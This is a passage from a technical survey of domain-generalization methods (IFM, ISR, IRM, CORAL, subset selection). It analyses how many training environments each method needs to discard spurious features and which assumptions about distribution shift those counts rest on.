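dimensions. When Δ is the difference between two covariance matrices, UΔUᵀ = 0 means that the projected covariances match.

To build such a projection, one keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero and pairs eigenvectors that have positive eigenvalues with ones that have negative eigenvalues. Each pair is replaced by a weighted sum of the two, with weights chosen so that the increase in variance along one eigenvector cancels the decrease along the other. In the example, Δ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the weighted sum is (1, 1)/√2. No larger projection is possible. If there are at least as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, any space of more than n₀ + n₋ dimensions contains a combination of only the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and the variance of that combination differs between the environments.

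In the model of Chen and colleagues, the invariant features correspond to the d_c zero eigenvalues of Δ, and the spurious features correspond, with probability 1, to positive or negative ones. Two environments thus leave at most half of the spurious dimensions. About half typically remain when M_e is the same in both environments, because there are then about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. If the spurious features vary more in one environment than in the other in every direction, their eigenvalues all have the same sign, and a single round removes all the spurious dimensions.

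Repeating this with two new environments per round halves the spurious dimensions each time, rounding down. A hundred dimensions become at most 50, then 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and finally 0. This takes seven rounds and 14 environments. In general, IFM with exact matching needs at most

2(⌊log₂ d_s⌋ + 1)

environments, where the brackets mean rounding down. A benchmark with six environments would be large enough for up to seven spurious dimensions.

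### Why each batch has to be new

Matching all 14 environments at once is not necessarily better. A projection would have to pass more tests, but the algorithm would choose it after seeing all of them. Suppose there are a hundred countries and a hundred uncorrelated aspects of background. In each country, a different aspect has variance 2 and the other 99 have variance 1. The sum of the aspects then has variance 101 in every country, so matching the covariances of all hundred countries would keep this sum.

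Counting unknowns suggests that the problem goes beyond this example. A direction in d_s dimensions has d_s − 1 free parameters, and each environment after the first adds one equation, which requires the variance along that direction to be the same as in the first. Some spurious direction should therefore match across all environments until there are about d_s + 1 of them, as many as IRM needs. This is only a rule of thumb, because the equations are quadratic and may have no real solutions. For joint matching, Chen and colleagues roughly estimate a lower number, at least d/d_c environments for inputs of dimension d. But they count the equations for a whole projection of d_c dimensions, and a single spurious direction is easier to match.

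IFM avoids this because it discards dimensions before it has used all the environments. The first round keeps at most 50 of the hundred spurious dimensions, chosen without reference to the other 12 environments. The remaining dimensions may still contain directions that match in all 14, but each round leaves fewer to choose from. At most one spurious direction is left for the last round, and it is fixed before the algorithm uses the final two environments, so the probability that its variance is the same in both is zero. Chen and colleagues say the batches are meant to prevent the environments from "colluding" to produce a solution that uses spurious features.

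The batches help only if the covariances contain independent random variation. The example of the hundred countries has no such variation, and the covariance matrices of any two countries differ in only two aspects of background. Each round would remove one dimension, and 50 spurious dimensions would remain after all hundred countries had been used.

IFM also needs to know d_c to decide when to stop. *Stationary subspace analysis for spatial data* (2026) calls the corresponding assumption in its own field "clearly unrealistic" and notes that even for time series there is no generally established way to estimate the dimension. With unlimited data, IFM would not need d_c, because each new pair of environments removes at least one spurious dimension if any remain. It could stop after the first round that removes nothing, which would require two more environments. With finite samples, IFM has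 the same difficulty as ISR, because no features match exactly.

### The published proof and its count

Chen and colleagues prove their theorem differently, which leads to a higher count. They show that in each round, with high probability, every projection onto many spurious directions has a large mismatch. The argument has four steps.

1. Fix one projection onto k spurious directions, with k at least 2. For each pair of environments in the batch, take the difference between the projected covariance matrices and add up the squares of its off-diagonal entries. There are k(k − 1) such entries per pair. For E environments, the probability that the total is close to zero is at most about exp(−a·E·k(k − 1)), where a is a constant.
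2. There are infinitely many projections, so choose a finite set such that every projection is close to one in the set. The logarithm of the number needed is about k(d_s − k) times a logarithmic factor L.
3. Add up the failure probabilities over the finite set, which is known as a union bound. The sum is small if E is larger than a constant times L·(d_s − k)/(k − 1).
4. Extend the result to all projections. Two projections that are close together have similar mismatches, so a fine enough finite set is sufficient.

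If k is half of d_s, the ratio (d_s − k)/(k − 1) is about 1, so a batch of about L environments rules out every projection that keeps half or more of the spurious dimensions. The same argument applies in later rounds, with the number of remaining spurious dimensions replacing d_s in the ratio. The argument treats the earlier projections as fixed, which is valid only if the new environments are independent of them. If the algorithm reused environments, the projection would depend on the same random matrices used to test it, and the bound in the first step would no longer apply.

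The factor L is the largest of 1, log(D/((k − 1)d_s)) and log(d_s/(k − 1)). The last term is a constant in the first round and increases by about log 2 each time k halves. The lemma that covers all rounds together requires a batch size of order log(D/d_s) + log d_s.

The theorem gives the batch size as Ω̃(1), which hides logarithmic factors. The paper multiplies this by O(log d_s) rounds to get its stated total of O(log d_s) environments. Including the hidden factor makes the total of order log² d_s if D is a fixed power of d_s. That is still far below d_s when d_s is very large, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a number for any particular problem. For example, it doesn't show that fewer than 101 environments are enough for 100 spurious dimensions.

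The proof also does not support Chen and colleagues' claim that the probability of failure is exponentially small in d_s. The union bound supports this in the first rounds, but the exponent k(k − 1)E is much smaller than d_s once only a few spurious dimensions remain.

Counting eigenvalues avoids both difficulties and gives a logarithmic total with a known constant, with probability 1. However, it shows only that the mismatch of a spurious direction is not exactly zero, and a learner with finite samples needs a margin above zero. The published proof provides such a margin in the early rounds, where its probability bound holds, by showing that the total mismatch is at least a constant times E·k(k − 1)·d_s.

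### ERM and IRM under the same assumption

Random covariances might help other methods as much as they help IFM. Chen and colleagues prove separate negative results for ERM and IRM.

The ERM result concerns test environments that copy the training environments but reverse the sign of the spurious class means. It takes σ_c² I as the covariance of the invariant features and σ_s² I as the fixed part M_e of the spurious covariance. Suppose that a linear classifier, with weights scaled to length 1, has an accuracy of at least

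Φ(2|μ_c| / min(σ_c, σ_s))

in every training environment, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and μ_c is the invariant class mean. It is then wrong at least half of the time in every reversed environment. The reason is that invariant features alone cannot produce such high accuracy. The spurious features must contribute at least as much to the classifier's average score as the invariant ones do, so reversing their sign makes the total zero or negative.

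For an invariant feature with class mean 1 and variance 1, and σ_s at least 1, the threshold is 97.7 percent. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature can reach at most 84 percent accuracy. The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers with training accuracy between these figures, and it doesn't prove that ERM exceeds the threshold. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM plausibly does when spurious features greatly outnumber invariant ones, because |μ_c| is then likely to be small and the threshold close to one half. But the random part of the covariance makes the spurious features noisier, so whether ERM exceeds the threshold also depends on how large their class means are. The theorem also assumes that E is at most d_s, although the proof never uses this. The theorem is about accurate classifiers and gives no minimum number of environments for ERM.

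The IRM result does involve a count. A weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights u, satisfies IRM's constraint if

uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e for every training environment e,

because the best coefficient on this feature is then 1 everywhere. When all spurious features had the same variance, a rescaling turned this condition into a linear equation. Now each environment defines an ellipsoid in the space of weights. All the ellipsoids pass through the origin, which stands for a feature that is always zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if E is at most d_s and the class means are linearly independent, the ellipsoids also meet at some other point.

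For environments 1 and 2 in the table above, the ellipsoids are two ellipses:

2u1² + u2² = 2u1 and u1² + 2u2² = 2u2.

At the origin, each ellipse is perpendicular to the class mean of its environment. The means (2, 0) and (0, 2) are not parallel, so the ellipses cross there instead of just touching. Two closed curves in a plane that cross at every meeting point meet an even number of times, because each time one enters the other it must also leave. The ellipses must therefore meet at a second point, which is (2/3, 2/3). This point gives the feature s1 + s2, the one that passes the matching test.

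In higher dimensions, the first d_s − 1 ellipsoids generally intersect in closed curves, which cross the last ellipsoid an even number of times. A limiting argument covers the exceptional cases. The result holds for all invertible covariance matrices, so it does not depend on the random part.

With environments 1 and 2, IRM would use both the invariant feature and s1 + s2. The combined classifier satisfies the constraint and is right about 94 percent of the time in both environments. In environment 3 its accuracy falls to about 42 percent.

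Both results show that failure is possible under stated conditions. In a 2021 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with so few environments. In the abstract published in 2022, they wrote that both "can fail to find the optimal invariant predictor", which is closer to what the theorems prove.

### A simpler algorithm with two environments

An appendix to the paper gives an algorithm that needs only two environments under the smoothed covariance assumption. Like Wang and colleagues' ISR-Cov, it finds the spurious subspace by subtracting one covariance matrix from another, which works here because the difference has rank d_s with probability 1. It then removes that subspace and computes a linear classifier directly from the remaining class mean and covariance.

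IFM can need more environments because it applies a weaker test. The subtraction algorithm keeps a direction p only if Δp = 0, which requires the covariance between that feature and every input to be the same in both environments. IFM requires only UΔUᵀ = 0, which means the covariances among the features it keeps must be the same, though their covariances with discarded features can differ. For example, the sum s1 + s2 has variance 3 in environments 1 and 2, so it passes IFM's test. But its covariance with s1 is 2 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, so the subtraction algorithm excludes it.

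In this model, IFM has no advantage over subtraction. Constructing the largest matching projection for two environments requires computing the eigenvectors of Δ, and those with eigenvalue zero already give the invariant features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the simpler method but call it "extremely brittle" because it relies on details of the model, such as Gaussian features. They analyse matching because practitioners apply it to neural networks and real data, and they wanted to explain why it might work better than ERM and IRM.

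As with ISR-Cov, the subtraction itself doesn't depend on Gaussian features. A more serious weakness is that the invariant features must be uncorrelated with the spurious ones within each class, or at least have the same covariance with them in both environments. Suppose there is one invariant feature c, with variance 1 in both environments, and one spurious feature s. In the first environment, s has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with c. In the second, s has variance 2 and its covariance with c is 0.5. The difference Δ between the covariance matrices is then invertible, so no nonzero direction p satisfies Δp = 0. If the subtraction algorithm has to keep one dimension, it returns roughly c − 0.4s.

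Matching does better here, but IFM can still fail. The variance of c is the same in both environments, so c passes the test. But c − s also passes, because its variance is 2 in both, and the two covariance matrices give no reason to prefer one over the other. If IFM keeps c − s, it permanently discards c. The proof that IFM never loses an invariant feature assumes the same independence that the subtraction algorithm needs. Matching three or more environments jointly would usually resolve the ambiguity.

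Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, worked out how many environments joint matching takes in this more general setting. If the covariance matrices are arbitrary except that they agree on some d_c-dimensional projection, that projection is the only one of its size on which they agree when

E − 1 > 2d_s/(d_c + 1).

This means three environments for one invariant and one spurious feature, as in the example, and 22 for nine invariant and a hundred spurious dimensions. Király and colleagues had earlier proved that about d_s/2 environments are enough when means and covariances are matched together. Király and Larsen work with complex numbers, so fewer environments may be enough for some real data. Their count is lower than the d_s + 1 suggested above for joint matching because changes in the covariance between c and s also help rule out spurious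 directions. In the model of Chen and colleagues, that covariance is always zero, so a spurious direction has fewer equations to satisfy.

### How IFM differs from CORAL

Of the methods used in practice, IFM is closest to correlation alignment (CORAL). CORAL trains a network to predict the label while penalizing differences between environments in the means and covariances of the learned features. Chen and colleagues test a version whose penalty compares features within each class.

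CORAL does not require its projection to have perpendicular rows of length 1. It can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking all features, without removing any spurious ones, and the classifier can compensate with larger weights. CORAL also learns its features and its classifier together, so it may keep a spurious feature that predicts the label well despite the penalty. IFM selects its features before it fits a classifier. CORAL normally matches all environments at the last layer of the network, whereas IFM matches a new batch of environments in each round.

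Chen and colleagues present their theorem as the first theoretical justification for algorithms that match feature distributions. It supports the general idea that matching can exclude spurious features when the invariant ones have a fixed distribution within each class. But the proof relies on perpendicular projections and new batches, and CORAL uses neither. If the rule of thumb for joint matching is right, a linear method that matches all environments at once would still need about d_s + 1 environments. The theorem is better seen as a reason to try matching at several layers, which outperformed ordinary CORAL in the paper's experiments with noisy images of digits.

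### The same algorithm under different assumptions

The table gives the number of environments for a hundred spurious dimensions, assuming that data is unlimited and that the invariant features are independent of the spurious ones within each class. In the middle column, all spurious features share one variance, which differs between environments.

| Method | One shared variance | Smoothed covariance |
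|---|---|---|
| IRM | At least 101 | At least 101 |
| Matching all environments at once | 2 | About 101 (rule of thumb) |
| IFM with two environments per round | 2 | 14 |
| Subtracting two covariance matrices | 2 | 2 |

The figures for IRM assume linearly independent class means and spurious features strong enough for IRM to select them. In the middle column, matching needs only two environments because the variances along all spurious directions rise or fall together. Under the smoothed assumption, increases in variance along some directions can offset decreases along others.

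The logarithmic number of environments thus results from applying one algorithm to one kind of shift. It is not a general property of matching, nor is it the minimum for the smoothed model, where subtraction needs only two environments. If the spurious covariances were the same in every environment and only the class means moved, neither covariance-only IFM nor subtraction would remove anything, however many environments were available. ISR-Mean would find the invariant features from 101 environments.

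## What the small counts assume about how spurious features shift

For a hundred spurious dimensions, the methods described so far need two, 14 or 101 training environments. These numbers depend on how environments such as hospitals, countries or cameras differ. ISR and IFM assume that the training environments change every spurious direction but leave the distribution of the invariant features within each class unchanged. They also assume a known d_c, an environment label for every example, and unlimited data. The logarithmic count for IFM also requires the changes to be random and independent.

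### Whether every spurious direction moves

A method can reject a spurious feature only if something about that feature changes between training environments. ISR-Mean needs a change in the class mean, while ISR-Cov and IFM need a change in the covariance matrix. The guarantees require such changes in every spurious direction, which includes weighted sums of spurious features as well as the individual features.

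Real environments may not differ in that many ways. Suppose a hundred spurious aspects of a chest X-ray, such as brightness and sharpness, depend on three underlying causes: the age of the scanner, the exposure setting and the share of patients X-rayed in bed. If the effects of these causes add up, the spurious class mean in hospital e is

μ_e = μ_0 + L f_e,

where f_e lists the strengths of the three causes in that hospital and L is a fixed matrix with 100 rows and three columns. The difference between two hospitals is L(f_e − f_e′), which always lies in the same three-dimensional space. Four hospitals usually reveal the whole of that space, and a thousand more of the same kind reveal no new direction. Covariance matrices have the same limitation if the causes affect them only through L. The difference between two of them then has a rank of at most three, so ISR-Cov and IFM can identify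 at most three spurious dimensions.

As long as only these three causes vary, the other 97 dimensions have the same relation to the label in every hospital, so a classifier can safely use them. Low rank even helps in this case, because four hospitals are enough instead of 101.

Problems arise when a new cause of shift appears, such as a scanner whose software sharpens edges. Suppose a classifier uses the invariant feature c and an independent edge feature s, each with class mean 1 and variance 1. Its accuracy in the training hospitals is 92 percent. If the new software reverses the sign of the class mean of s, accuracy falls to 50 percent, compared with 84 percent for a classifier that uses c alone. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) states a similar condition for a method that equalizes gradients across environments, which is that shifts in new data must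 have a type and direction already found among the training environments.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, write that conditions for identifying the right predictor "are rarely satisfied" in practice. They study linear regression with hidden confounding, where the label is y = β·x + ξ and the noise ξ is correlated with x. Environments differ by a random shift added to x, and this shift may be zero in some directions.

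A one-dimensional case shows what a missing shift costs. Let β be 1, let x have variance 1 when there is no shift, and let its covariance with ξ be 0.5. Ordinary regression then gives a coefficient of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from confounding. If the mean square of the shift at test time can be as large as M, the coefficient with the lowest worst-case error is

1 + 0.5/(1 + M).

The best coefficient is 1.5 for M = 0 and 1.1 for M = 4, and it approaches 1 as M grows. With a second training environment whose shift has a known size, one could work out how much of the 1.5 is due to confounding. Without one, the data are consistent with many values of β, each with a different best coefficient.

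Kostin and colleagues therefore look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over all parameter values that fit the training data. They prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this setting. In their tests on gene-expression data, the gap between those methods' error and the best achievable error grew as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

### Random and structured shifts

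Chen and colleagues rule out the three-cause structure by assumption. They add a random matrix to the spurious covariance in each environment, so each new environment changes the covariance in every direction and in its own way. The logarithmic count requires this matrix to have full rank. In the earlier example, where each of a hundred countries changed a single aspect of the background, IFM removed only one dimension per round.

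Some real shifts look random and widespread. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, examined gene expression in 44 human tissues from 450 donors and treated each tissue as an environment. They picked 1,000 random pairs of genes and measured how each pair varies together in each tissue. If tissues differ through many small random changes, the deviations from a target tissue should follow a normal distribution, and they did when the target was the brain cortex.

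However, the shifts were not independent. For one pair of tissues, the values in one explained 71 percent of the variance in the other, while for another pair they explained 2 percent. The weighted average of four other tissues that best approximated the brain cortex gave the frontal cortex a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17 and the two fat tissues almost nothing. Hospitals in one chain or cameras from one manufacturer may be related in the same way.

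A new environment adds less information when its shift is correlated with the shifts in existing environments. If the shifts in two environments are equally large and have a correlation of 0.84 (71 percent shared variance), the variance of their difference is only 16 percent of what it would be if they were independent. A learner that compares class means would then need about six times as many examples to detect the difference.

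The same evidence raises a more basic difficulty, which is that there may be no invariant representation to recover. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that this may happen when small random changes affect every part of a distribution. In their model, even the expected label for a given set of inputs shifts slightly between environments. They therefore weight training environments by how closely they resemble the target. This requires unlabelled target data, so it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

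The main defence of the random model comes from smoothed analysis. Perfect low-rank structure is unlikely, because hospitals also differ in many minor ways. A set of d_s differences in class means fails to span the spurious subspace only if a certain determinant is exactly zero. If the differences are subject to a random disturbance with a continuous distribution, however small, the determinant is zero with probability zero. With unlimited data, a learner could then find every spurious direction.

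With finite data, small disturbances may be impossible to detect. Suppose the class mean along some spurious direction differs by one standard deviation between two hospitals. With eight examples of the class from each hospital, the standard error of the estimated difference is half the true difference. If the true difference is only a hundredth of a standard deviation, reaching the same ratio takes 80,000 examples from each hospital.

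The number of examples needed grows even faster for methods based on covariances. If the entries of the random matrix G_e in the model of Chen and colleagues had a small standard deviation s instead of 1, the mismatch between environments would shrink in proportion to s². The number of examples needed would grow in proportion to 1/s⁴, so halving s would require 16 times as much data.

### Diversity and the amount of data

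Zhou and colleagues derive explicit conditions for a model in which the label is y = w·z_c + ε and the spurious features in environment e are

z_e = μ_e y + η,

where ε and η are independent Gaussian noise. The vector μ_e describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. The environments differ only in this vector. The matrix F, which combines the differences μ_e − μ_e′ between all pairs of environments, has a rank of at most E − 1.

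If F has full rank d_s, the invariant subspace is identifiable except in a set of cases with probability zero. Any other subspace with d_c dimensions must contain some spurious component, and full rank ensures that the strength of this component's association with the label differs between at least two environments. The distribution of the label given the projected inputs then also differs between those environments, unless several effects cancel. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant subspace, because all environments have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels and every subspace looks invariant.

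Between these extremes, the critical number of examples per environment is n* = C · d_c · d_s / (E · γ²). Here γ is the largest difference between two environments in any single coordinate of μ_e, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The product d_c·d_s is the number of free parameters that describe a d_c-dimensional subspace of the input space. With n > 2n* examples per environment, some estimator has an expected squared error of at most a constant times d_c·d_s/(n·E·γ²). With fewer than n*/2, every estimator has a large error on at least one problem of this type. Zhou and colleagues call this change a phase transition. If γ stays above a fixed level, the best achievable rate is d_c·d_s/(n·E), where n·E is the total number of examples.

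For example, with four invariant dimensions, 16 spurious dimensions, 20 environments and γ = 0.4, the formula gives n* = 64C/(20 · 0.16) = 20C examples per environment. Halving γ to 0.2 raises this to 80C. Using 80 environments instead of 20 would bring it back to 20C, provided they were equally diverse.

The formula also requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least a constant times γ². This condition excludes the hospitals with three causes. Their spurious means may differ greatly in every coordinate, which makes γ large. But the means never vary along 97 directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of F is zero, and collecting more X-rays from these hospitals would not help.

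To get the factor 1/E, Zhou and colleagues also assume that the pooled data contain a minimum amount of information per example about every direction of the subspace. If each aspect of the background changed in only one country, all the evidence about that aspect would come from that country, and adding other countries wouldn't reduce the number of pictures needed from it.

Their simulations support the importance of diversity but do not test the full-rank theorem. The default setting has four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant, so F has rank at most three, while the theorem requires rank 16. Even so, when γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.6, the invariant share of the four features the learner selected rose from 20 percent, the level of random guessing, to 100 percent. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70 to 100 percent. Four environments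 were enough because the learner observed the features unmixed, so it needed visible variation in each spurious feature but not in every weighted sum of them.

### Features given labels, or labels given features

ISR and feature matching require the distribution of the invariant features within each class, P(z_c | y), to be the same across environments, whereas IRM requires the expected label given those features, E[y | z_c], to be the same. Chen and colleagues note that CORAL and other widely used matching methods also rely on the first assumption.

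If the class proportions are fixed, assuming a fixed P(z_c | y) is stronger than assuming a fixed P(y | z_c). By Bayes' rule, P(z_c | y) and the class proportions determine P(y | z_c). But P(z_c | y) can change while P(y | z_c) stays fixed, because the features may become more or less common. When the class proportions vary, neither assumption implies the other.

Age and a blood test illustrate the difference. In the table, age affects the risk of one disease, which is 30 percent for older patients and 10 percent for younger ones at both hospitals. The blood test detects another disease and has a false-positive rate of 10 percent at both hospitals.

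| Feature | Quantity | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older patients among all patients | 50% | 80% |
| Age | Ill patients among older patients | 30% | 30% |
| Age | Older patients among ill patients | 75% | 92% |
| Blood test | Ill patients among all patients | 10% | 50% |
| Blood test | Positive results among ill patients | 90% | 90% |
| Blood test | Ill patients among positive results | 50% | 90% |

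IRM would keep age, because the risk at a given age is the same in both hospitals. It would discard the blood test, because a positive result means a 50 percent chance of illness in one hospital and a 90 percent chance in the other. A method that matches features within each class would instead keep the test and discard age, although age predicts illness equally well in both hospitals.

The matching assumption is therefore most plausible when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms or an animal's species determines its shape. Even then, a new hospital with a different proportion of ill patients needs a different decision threshold. The assumption is less plausible when the features cause the label, since the causes can be more common in some places than in others.

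Other researchers have tried to relax this assumption. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) addresses shifts in the distribution of the invariant features and assumes only that the causal mechanisms are the same in the training and test environments. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) allows both the label frequencies and the distribution of features within each class to change, and analyses separately how each change contributes to error in an unseen domain.

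Small violations are also a problem, because the guarantees need exact equality. If the variance of an animal's shape differs by 5 percent between countries, a method based on covariances treats it like a background feature whose variance differs by the same amount. A practical method needs a threshold for how much change to tolerate, and the theorems for ISR and IFM don't provide one.

### A known dimension and labelled environments

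With unlimited data, a learner that did not know d_c could estimate it by counting the directions that never change, but this count is wrong when the shifts are structured. For the hospitals with three causes, the count would be d_c + 97, because the learner cannot distinguish an invariant feature from a spurious one that stays constant.

Knowing the true d_c would not solve this problem, since it would show that 97 of the stable directions are spurious but not which ones. It would still be useful as a warning, because finding more stable directions than d_c means that the environments are not diverse enough.

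The methods also need each example to be labeled with its environment. These labels are often easy to get; hospitals, for example, know which patients they treated. Missing labels mainly reduce the amount of usable data. Wang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds and water birds appear on matching or mismatched backgrounds. A neural network trained by ERM had an accuracy of about 63 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. Applying ISR-Mean to the network's features, with environment labels for only 10 percent of the training images, raised this to 73.4 percent.

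However, Wang and colleagues defined the two environments by background, one with water and the other with land. Supplying such labels requires knowing what the spurious feature is. Labels such as hospital or year don't require this knowledge, but they may correspond less closely to the causes of the shift.

Wrong labels are more damaging than missing ones. If a quarter of the records from each of two equally large hospitals are labeled with the other hospital's name, the difference between their average inputs is halved, and detecting it takes four times as many examples. The same thing happens with correct hospital names if the shift comes from the scanner, and an older model produced three quarters of the scans at one hospital and a quarter at the other. The hospital's name is then an imprecise label for the cause of the shift.

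### Guarantees for a population of environments

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) avoid most of these assumptions by settling for a weaker guarantee. They treat environments as random draws from a population, as ordinary learning theory treats examples. They assume that some predictor in a given class has reasonably low error in every environment of the population, but they assume nothing about linear mixing, invariant features or the form of the shifts.

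The learner picks the predictor whose highest error across the training environments is lowest. ERM can choose badly by this measure because it minimizes the average error. Dwork and colleagues give the example of one predictor with an error of 30 percent in every environment and another with no errors in half of the environments and 50 percent in the rest. ERM selects the second, whose average error is 25 percent.

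The guarantee is that, with high probability, the chosen predictor's error is at most a threshold τ, such as 30 percent, in all but a small fraction of the environments in the population. The number of training environments this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension, g, which measures how freely predictors can do well in some environments and badly in others. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below τ − α in every environment in the first group and above τ in every environment in the second, where α is a fixed margin. The dimension g is the size of the largest shattered set.

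If g is large, good results in some environments say little about the others. Dwork and colleagues prove that with E training environments, the fraction of the population in which the error exceeds τ is at most of order

(g · log² E + log(1/δ)) / E,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This assumes that the best predictor in the class has an error somewhat below τ − α everywhere. They also prove a lower bound of order (g + log(1/δ))/E, for a slightly larger family of environments and a slightly stricter threshold, so the result is nearly optimal.

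The dimension g can be as small as 1 if all the environments are similar. In general, it is at most of order v · log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of predictors. For linear classifiers with a constant term, v is the number of inputs plus one, so this bound grows linearly with the number of inputs, as IRM's count does. For these classifiers, g is much smaller than the bound only if the environments restrict which predictors can succeed in each one.

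A predictor can satisfy this guarantee and still rely on a spurious feature. Suppose a classifier of animal shapes has an error of 20 percent in every country, while a classifier of backgrounds has an error of 10 percent in 98 percent of countries and 90 percent in the rest. If the learner draws 20 countries at random, there is a 67 percent chance that none of them is an exception and it picks the background classifier. That classifier meets a guarantee of at most 30 percent error in 98 percent of countries, even though it is wrong 90 percent of the time in the others.

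| | Recovering the invariant features | Bounding the error for a population |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the environments | Shifts in every spurious direction, with fixed invariant features | Random draws from one population |
| Assumption about the predictors | The best invariant predictor is linear | One predictor in the class does well in every environment |
| Test environments covered | Any in which the invariant features behave as before | Most of those in the same population |
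| What the learner obtains | The best predictor without spurious features | An error below a chosen threshold |

Random sampling is a strong assumption too. Dwork and colleagues' motivating example is medicine, where results from well-funded research hospitals have to work in remote communities. If the training data come only from research hospitals, those hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, so the theorem doesn't cover the remote ones. It also doesn't cover a change that affects the whole population after training, such as a new type of scanner.

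### Features that only some environments share

All the methods for recovering invariant features treat additional training environments as helpful or, at worst, redundant. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) objects that requiring invariance across more environments can remove useful features. Suppose yellow ear tags identify cows in eight of ten countries, while farmers in the other two put them on camels. Matching features across the eight countries keeps the ear tag, but matching across all ten discards it.

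Nguyen and colleagues analyse an objective that rewards a representation for the information it provides about the label and penalises it for each pair of environments between which its class-conditional distributions differ. Adding an environment adds penalties that cannot be negative, so the best achievable value cannot rise. If the best representation is exactly invariant for every set of environments, the information it provides about the label also cannot increase as environments are added.

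This decline doesn't show that the lost features were useful, because a representation also loses information about the label when a method correctly discards the background of a cow picture. In the linear models of the earlier sections, the loss stops once only the invariant features remain. The objection is stronger when environments fall into groups that each have their own stable relations. In that case, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a separate representation for each group can preserve predictive information that a single invariant representation may discard.

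Their method uses a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sets how much each of several specialized parts, the experts, contributes to the prediction. Training aligns features mainly between environments that rely on the same expert. For a new country, the router has to select experts from the input alone. If it handles a country where camels wear ear tags as if it were one of the eight, the ear tag misleads the classifier. The theorem shows which information the representations can preserve, but it doesn't bound the error in a new environment.

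Nguyen and colleagues also report an experiment in which test accuracy first rose and then fell as they added training environments under a fixed training budget. They attribute the decline to excessive invariance. The fixed budget may also have contributed, since more environments leave less training for each. But their own method did not show the same decline, which suggests the budget was not the only cause.

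A classifier that has to work in every possible country should discard the ear tag, because a new country may resemble the two exceptions. But if new countries come from the same population as the ten in training, discarding the ear tag lowers accuracy in most of them.

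## Selecting among observed variables with two environments

The methods described so far treat the input as an unknown mixture, like the pixels of a photograph. In a table of patient records, each column may already be a meaningful variable, such as age or length of stay, so the learner only has to decide which columns to use. Two environments can be enough for this, no matter how many columns are spurious, but the learner may have to search through a vast number of subsets of columns.

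### Why the count can fall to two

A set of d observed variables has 2^d subsets. A learner can fit a regression on each subset in each environment and reject any subset whose coefficients differ between environments.

Suppose two hospitals differ only in the class means of a hundred spurious aspects of an X-ray. If the features are Gaussian with class means μ and −μ and the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier on a subset S has coefficients 2Σ_S⁻¹μ_S, where Σ_S is the covariance matrix within a class. If the second hospital has class means μ′ and −μ′, the coefficients differ by 2Σ_S⁻¹(μ_S − μ′_S), which is zero only if the class means in S are the same in both hospitals. If the means of all the spurious aspects differ, even through a single cause such as a new scanner, comparing the hospitals rules out every subset that contains a spurious aspect. But a learner that observes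 only an unknown mixture of the aspects also has to consider weighted sums, and 99 linearly independent sums of the hundred aspects have the same class mean in both hospitals.

Counting equations gives the general reason. A subset of m variables has m regression coefficients, which must make the prediction error uncorrelated with each of the m variables in every environment. Two environments therefore impose 2m equations on m unknowns. A weighted sum of variables counts as one feature, so it has to satisfy only one equation per environment, and its weights can be chosen freely.

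A wrong subset can still pass by coincidence, but for each one, the environments that produce the coincidence usually have probability zero. Because there are finitely many subsets, the probability that any wrong one passes is then also zero. Weighted sums, however, form a continuum, and with few environments some sum almost always passes, even though any particular sum is unlikely to.

### A case with three variables

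Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example with one cause and two effects of the target Y. One could read Y as the severity of an illness, X1 as exposure to a pollutant, X2 as the number of tests doctors order and X3 as the length of stay. In both hospitals Y = X1 + ε0. The effects follow different equations:

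Hospital 1: X2 = (2/3)Y + (1/3)ε2 and X3 = (2/3)Y + (1/3)ε3;

Hospital 2: X2 = (1/2)Y + √(1/2)·ε2 and X3 = (1/4)Y + √(7/8)·ε3.

X1 and all the noise terms ε are independent standard normal variables. The table gives the regression coefficients for every non-empty subset.

| Variables used | Coefficients in hospital 1 | Coefficients in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| X3 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
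| X1, X2 | 0.20, 1.20 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| X1, X3 | 0.20, 1.20 | 0.93, 0.27 |
| X2, X3 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.93, 0.27 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.11, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.18 |

Only X1 by itself keeps its coefficient. ERM on the pooled data would instead predict 0.43·X1 + 0.75·X2 + 0.29·X3.

If the learner could also use weighted sums, X2 − 0.94·X3 would pass, because its coefficient is about 0.37 in both hospitals. A third hospital could rule it out. If both effects there followed X2's equation from hospital 2, the sum's coefficient would be about 0.06.

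### Invariant causal prediction

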